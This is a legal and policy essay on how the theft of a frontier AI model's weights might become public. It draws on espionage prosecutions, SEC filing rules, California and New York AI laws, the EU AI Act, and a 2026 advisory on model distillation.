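| January 29, 2026 | A San Francisco jury convicts him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets |

The public learned of the theft 95 days after Google noticed the suspicious upload and less than two years after the copying began. There was a practical reason for secrecy in the first weeks, since an announcement in December might have prompted Ding to leave the country sooner. He had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, the day after the search.

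The case had few of the obstacles that usually slow a hacking prosecution. Google knew the suspect's name because he had used his own work account. He lived in California, where agents could arrest him without another country's help. The main evidence was in Google's records, so prosecutors did not need to reveal how an intelligence agency had obtained information. If a foreign service had taken the same files through a chain of rented servers, Google might have known which files were taken, but prosecutors might have had nobody to charge.

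### Thefts that never lead to charges

Investigators can trace a theft to a country or a military unit without learning who carried it out. Even in the 2014 case, prosecutors attributed the removal of Alcoa's emails to "unidentified individuals". They included it as part of a wider conspiracy, and the earliest intrusion they charged as a separate crime dated from February 2010. Prosecutors must also charge most federal crimes within five years. A grand jury can usually meet that deadline with a sealed indictment, which can stay secret after the deadline passes, but a theft that a company discovers more than five years later may be too old to charge on its own.

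Prosecutors also need evidence they are willing to show a defendant. The Unit 61398 hackers made this easier by using American companies' services. One company's records showed someone activating the group's domains at the start of the Shanghai working day and switching them off at lunchtime and on weekends. Investigators could use such records without exposing a spy. If the only proof had come from a source like the hacked Russian security camera, officials might have preferred not to bring charges. A judge can allow summaries in place of some classified evidence, but the department still has to prepare in case a defendant like Xu appears and contests it.

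Officials must also decide that charges are worth the diplomatic trouble. According to a USC database, the Obama administration had decided in 2013 to confront China publicly over hacking, and Chinese military hackers had penetrated hundreds of American organizations since 2002. The APT10 charges appeared on the same day as a British accusation, and several other allies issued statements in support. The charges had been sealed for three days, too short for a realistic attempt to catch two men in China, so the seal probably served to coordinate the announcement.

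The indictments cover only a small share of the victims. J. Keith Mularski, who led the 2014 investigation for the FBI, said that the same officers had hacked hundreds of other American companies, according to TribLIVE's *FBI investigator*. The Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* also quotes James Comey, then the FBI's director, on "many more victims". The Hafnium campaign compromised more than 12,700 American organizations, according to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*. That announcement describes only two universities and a law firm, and does not name them.

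Prosecutors need intrusions with good evidence and a suitable court, and for a public accusation they may prefer victims whose losses are easy to explain. Indictments therefore probably underrepresent quiet thefts by careful hackers, and they omit thefts that nobody noticed.

For the same reason, the lags can't be used to forecast. The five in the table average 7.6 years, but the average depends on when each count starts. If the APT10 count starts with the service-provider campaign in 2014, the average falls to 6.0. Whatever the starting dates, the average leaves out cases that are still sealed or that prosecutors will never bring.

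The average delay in known cases can understate how long intrusions stay secret. Suppose foreign services steal secrets from ten companies in 2027. Prosecutors announce charges over three of the thefts, after two, five and eight years, and never charge anyone over the other seven. A researcher who averages the known delays in 2033 gets three and a half years, because the third case is still secret. In 2035, the average is five years. But five years after the thefts, indictments had revealed only two of the ten, and the seven that never led to charges could still be secret in 2050.

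## What a government request could hide if a frontier model's weights were stolen

Prosecutors may never charge anyone over the theft of a frontier model's weights, so the public can't count on an indictment to reveal it. Earlier disclosure would depend largely on whether the developer was publicly traded, because only listed companies have a deadline for telling investors. A company about to go public must either tell buyers about the theft or postpone the sale.

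The same theft could happen at each kind of company. In this example, engineers find on Monday, September 13, 2027, that an intruder has copied the weights of their company's best model, and the evidence points to a foreign intelligence service. The FBI asks the company to say nothing, because an American agency can see the server that received the copy and wants to track where the file goes.

### Google, Microsoft or Meta

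The FBI's request would not suspend a listed developer's duty to file under Item 1.05. If the company decided on September 20 that the theft was material, it would have to tell investors by Friday, September 24, unless the Attorney General authorized a delay. If he granted every delay in full, the last would end on Saturday, January 22, 2028. The public would probably learn of the theft the following Monday, 19 weeks after the discovery.

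Officials would have to show that the filing itself created a substantial risk. They might struggle to argue that it would expose their source, because a foreign intelligence service that has copied an enormous file knows the victim may notice the transfer in its logs. They could argue more convincingly that the service would move the file as soon as it read about the theft, and that agents would lose their chance to follow or destroy it.

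The company might avoid all this by finding the theft immaterial. It could argue that the theft would not interrupt any service and that the model cost little to train compared with the company's profit. Gemini Ultra, for example, reportedly cost nearly $200 million to train, which is 0.2% of the roughly $100 billion in profit that Google's parent, Alphabet, made in 2024. This argument would be weak for a company's best model, since investors value these companies partly for their lead in AI. It would be stronger for an older model. Meta has already published the weights of many of its models, so a spy would gain nothing by copying those.

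Google has kept quiet about a security problem before, apparently without any request from officials. In March 2018 it found a flaw that had exposed private data on its social network, Google+. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators, and Google's parent, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw that October. The Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue in *In re Alphabet* (2021), reasoning that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

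If Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta still reported quarterly, the theft of the weights would raise the same problem by November 9, 2027, when their reports for the quarter ending September 30 would be due. The Attorney General's delay could still be in effect, but it would not cover those reports.

### A private company, and OpenAI's silence in 2023

A privately held developer would have no investor filing for the Attorney General to delay, and it would not owe anyone a breach notice. The FBI's request would therefore not suspend any duty to disclose, and the company would have no deadline for making the theft public.

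OpenAI decided not to publicly disclose a smaller theft. *The New York Times* reported on July 4, 2024, that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its AI designs from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but kept the theft from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security and did not tell the FBI.

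No government request appears to have been involved. The executives also judged who the hacker was without asking the agency best placed to check. After the breach, OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 and denied that his concerns were the reason.

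The theft of a private developer's weights could still become public through a listed partner. The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident covers any information on a registrant's systems, including information that belongs to others. If a spy took OpenAI's weights by breaking into Microsoft's data centers, Microsoft would have to consider whether the theft was material to its own shareholders. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, so the loss could affect it both as the breached company and as a shareholder in OpenAI.

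Private developers sometimes arrange for employees to sell shares to outside investors, and the main antifraud rule covers those sales too. A developer that hid the theft from the buyers could face a lawsuit. But it could tell them under a confidentiality agreement without informing the public.

### A company about to sell shares

Anthropic is now a listed company with the same duties to investors as Google. On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft registration statement for its first public sale of shares. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on October 26. The shares began trading on November 19, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

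Nothing suggests that anyone stole Anthropic's weights during those months. But if the company had discovered a theft on October 1 and the FBI had asked it to keep quiet, a delay determination from the Attorney General would not have helped. That determination covers only the Form 8-K, which a company doesn't normally have to file before its first public offering. The duty to tell buyers the truth comes from another law, the Securities Act of 1933. Section 11 of that act lets buyers sue if the registration statement left out a material fact that it needed when it took effect. Good faith is no defense, so a letter from the Justice Department would not excuse the omission.

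A separate SEC rule, Rule 171, keeps classified information out of prospectuses. The company could therefore leave out what an agency told it about the thief in a classified briefing. Its own logs of the theft would not be classified, so the rule would not let it leave out the theft itself.

Damages could be large, though the law limits them to losses below the offering price. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offering price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), so if the offering price was $100, an early buyer would have paid $134. If the shares were worth $90 when he sued, he could recover only $10 of his $44 loss. But if the omitted theft pushed all $81.3 billion worth of shares 10% below the offering price, the claims could reach about $8.1 billion.

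The company's other choice would have been to delay the sale, which it could have done without giving a reason. Anthropic (2026) noted in October that nobody could buy the shares until the registration statement took effect, and the statement's cover let the company keep amending it to postpone that date. Delaying as a favor to the FBI would have been expensive, however, and reporters would have asked what had gone wrong.

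Refusing the FBI might also have seemed risky. In June, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) described the problem as the government's power to shut the company down. An executive who had just read that might rather postpone the offering than quarrel with the government.

A registration statement can also contain clues. Anthropic's has 90 pages on risk (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) lists cyber threats among the risks the filing connects with China. A company must publish its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*). Readers can then compare the drafts to see when a warning about stolen weights changed.

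OpenAI is at an earlier stage. It has filed confidentially for an offering, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, but appears not to have listed yet. Its finance chief told staff in August 2026 that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). If OpenAI discovered a theft before it filed publicly, it could describe the theft in a confidential draft that only the SEC's staff would read.

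| Developer | Duty to tell the public | What the FBI's request would suspend | When the public would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | A Form 8-K if the theft is material, and accurate regular reports | Nothing, though the Attorney General can postpone the Form 8-K | September 24, 2027, or about January 24, 2028, with every delay, but possibly never if the theft is immaterial |
| Private | Usually none | Nothing, because there is no duty to suspend | No set date |
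| Preparing to list | A prospectus with all the material facts it needs | Nothing | Before the sale, or at no set date if the company gives up the sale |

### What California and New York require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers very few thefts of model weights. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report the copying of a model's weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer would not have to report a theft by a foreign intelligence service that used the model to sort intercepted emails, because that use would cause no injury. An analysis for the California State Assembly set out the same definition, so legislators could see the limit.

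SB 53 also requires developers to report harm from a "catastrophic risk", but that would rarely help. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, which doesn't include a fall in the developer's share price. The model must also have done something the law specifies, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

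A theft could become reportable long after it happened. If the foreign service used the stolen model to attack a hospital in March 2029, a patient died, and the developer connected the death to the theft on June 1, the developer would have 15 days to report. The deadline would be June 16, 21 months after it discovered the theft. If the developer found an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. In either case, it would have to know which model the attackers had used.

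Even a reported theft could stay secret, because the report goes to California's Office of Emergency Services and is exempt from the state's public records law. The office may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to national security and trade secrets. Starting in 2027, the office must publish an anonymized yearly summary that omits anything that would compromise national security.

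SB 53 does not let a federal official postpone the developer's report. But the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a defense contract could be worded to postpone the report. A large developer that wrongly failed to report would face a penalty of up to $1 million.

The law does make it harder to cover up a theft with reassuring statements. Large developers must publish their plans for securing unreleased weights, and may not mislead the public about whether they follow them. A developer could stay silent about the theft in the example, but it would take a legal risk if it kept praising its security.

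The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered thefts of weights that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The final version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, adopts some of California's key definitions, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The required contents of an incident report, as listed by IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, match California's item by item. New York seems likely to have copied California's definition of an incident too. If it did, it dropped the state rule best suited to a theft that has not yet caused visible harm.

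New York allows only 72 hours to file the report with its Department of Financial Services, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The department can also approve federal rules as an alternative standard, according to the law firm Davis Polk. California can do the same if the federal rule is about as strict as its own. A future federal rule that allows a national-security delay could therefore replace state deadlines that have no such exception.

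By early December 2026, the federal government had not written a rule requiring the theft of a model's weights to be announced. Press accounts of the June executive order and memorandum describe model testing and partnerships with developers, but no duty to announce a theft. No 2026 federal bill requiring an announcement appears to have become law.

### Five days to tell Brussels

The European Union comes closest to requiring a report of a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The accompanying code of practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of weights,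 and gives developers five days to report them. In the example, the report would be due on Saturday, September 18, six days before the filing to American investors.

The code is voluntary. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. Meta could argue that, under the act alone, a theft that has not harmed anyone is not yet a serious incident.

An American request could not suspend the European duty to report. The AI Act leaves national security to the EU's member states, but it has no procedure for a foreign government to postpone a developer's report. An Attorney General's determination affects only the American filing. The code allows for exceptional circumstances, so a developer could ask the AI Office for more time, but the office would not have to agree. A developer that breaks Article 55 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million,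 whichever is higher.

The conflict might be milder in practice, because the AI Office must keep what it receives confidential. A developer could report the theft to the office without disclosing it publicly. American officials might still not want a foreign regulator to know.

### When the agencies wanted publicity

American agencies sometimes go public when someone copies an AI model. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling U.S. AI models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* (2026) lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accused Moonshot of using 18 American models.

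The companies trained their own models on the American models' answers, a method Stan (2026) calls distillation in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies say the companies spread millions of requests across many accounts and cloud providers to avoid detection. The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million, arguing that the figure left out the cost of the data DeepSeek had extracted.

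Distillation does not require breaking into a network. The companies queried publicly available services, so they could imitate only the abilities that the answers revealed. A thief with the weights has the original model, including abilities nobody has thought to ask about. The agencies also believed that Beijing encouraged the copying but did not direct it, so it was not a state-sponsored intrusion.

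Publicity was useful against distillation because developers could still respond. A developer can close suspicious accounts, and its rivals and their cloud providers can use a warning to look for the same patterns. The agencies called for more information-sharing for this reason. Much of their evidence presumably came from the developers' own records, so publishing it would not have endangered a spy. If weights were stolen, the developer would have no account to close, and officials might know where the file went only because of a secret source.

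A White House that wanted to accuse China or justify stricter controls on AI chips might still announce the theft, even if the developer preferred silence. But the announcement might come late. The September advisory described copying that had started by late 2024, at least 20 months earlier, although a White House official had publicly accused Moonshot in June.

### How the secret could get out

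Somebody might tell a reporter about the theft. The OpenAI breach gives a rough idea of how long that takes. If about 400 employees heard about it in April 2023 and the news stayed private for 63 weeks, there was one leak in about 25,000 person-weeks. At that rate, 50 people would have a 90% chance of keeping a secret for a year, and 500 people would have a 35% chance. A single case is very weak evidence. The estimate overstates the risk of a leak because it leaves out secrets that never leaked, but people would also be much more tempted to reveal the theft of an entire model.

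A developer's employees have some legal protection if they report a theft to officials. California's SB 53 protects those who manage the risk of critical safety incidents. For this purpose, those incidents include thefts of weights that cause a loss of property, so the law should cover the people who guard the weights even if their company has no duty to report. An employee could tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority that the company's poor security created a specific and substantial danger to the public, if she had reasonable grounds to believe the danger could reach the law's catastrophic scale. New York dropped whistleblower protections from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

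Federal law also lets an employee report the silence to the SEC if it misleads investors, and companies may not stop her from doing so. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. A bill that Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers who report security lapses that could let a foreign entity acquire their company's technology, but it has apparently not become law. All of these protections are stronger for reports to officials or managers than for calls to reporters. If the government asked for the silence, her report might not get past the officials or managers who receive it.

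Outside assessors now work inside two of the main developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's registration statement as a commitment to embedded evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, in October 2026, that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes agreements with METR and three other organizations that let OpenAI redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

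These assessors mainly study how models behave and how the companies monitor them, so they might have no reason to read the logs of an intrusion. If they did learn of a theft, the developer could try to redact any mention of it. The terms still make a cover-up harder, because an assessor who thought a redaction went too far could complain or leave, and either would make people suspicious.

Members of Congress might learn of the theft in a classified briefing. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers into a subcommittee's record, and the Supreme Court upheld his immunity the next year. Members rarely disclose secrets this way, partly because their colleagues can discipline them or take away their access to classified information.

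The thief might also give himself away by using the model. An intelligence service that kept it for its own analysts would leave little for outsiders to notice. If a company sold access to the stolen model, researchers could compare its answers with the original's. But distilled models resemble their sources too, so after the September advisory most people would suspect distillation first. To show theft, researchers would need a more precise match, such as the same odd reactions to strings of nonsense or nearly identical probabilities for each next word. Theft would be much easier to prove if the thief published the weights, but a spy is unlikely to do that.

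### Whether the public should know

The case for silence is strong at first. If the foreign service has only one copy of the weights, on a server that American agents can reach, the agents may be able to destroy or corrupt it. An announcement would end that chance. Other governments would also learn that a complete copy existed outside the developer's control, and some might try to buy or steal it. Officials could reasonably ask for a delay of several days, and perhaps several weeks if they could show that nobody had duplicated the file.

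After the theft, an announcement would tell the thief much less than everyone else. Hospitals, banks and software companies might want to prepare for attacks by someone with a frontier model and no restrictions on its use. Suppose the foreign intelligence service needs 60 days after the discovery to turn the model into a good hacking tool, and hospitals need 90 days after a warning to fix their weakest systems.

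| The public hears | Hospitals finish | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|
| September 24, day 11 | Day 101 | 41 |
| January 24, day 133 | Day 223 | 163 |

The full delay would leave the hospitals exposed for four more months. Officials could avoid some of this harm by telling hospitals to improve their defenses without mentioning the theft, much as they could have recommended encrypted calls earlier during Salt Typhoon. But hospitals have heard general security advice for years, and many have not found the money to follow it. Knowing about the theft would give them a better reason to fund those improvements.

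Voters and legislators also have an interest in knowing about a theft, because they have to decide how well developers must protect their models and whether companies should train models they can't protect. Security reviews in 2026 reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below a level meant to stop criminals, not foreign governments. Proof that a government had stolen a model would matter more in that debate than another expert's rating. A company that keeps a theft secret and loses no customers or investors also has less reason to spend heavily on preventing the next one.

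Officials could often protect a source by withholding how they learned of the theft while still letting the developer announce it. That would not work if only an intelligence agency had detected the theft, because even a one-sentence announcement might expose the source.
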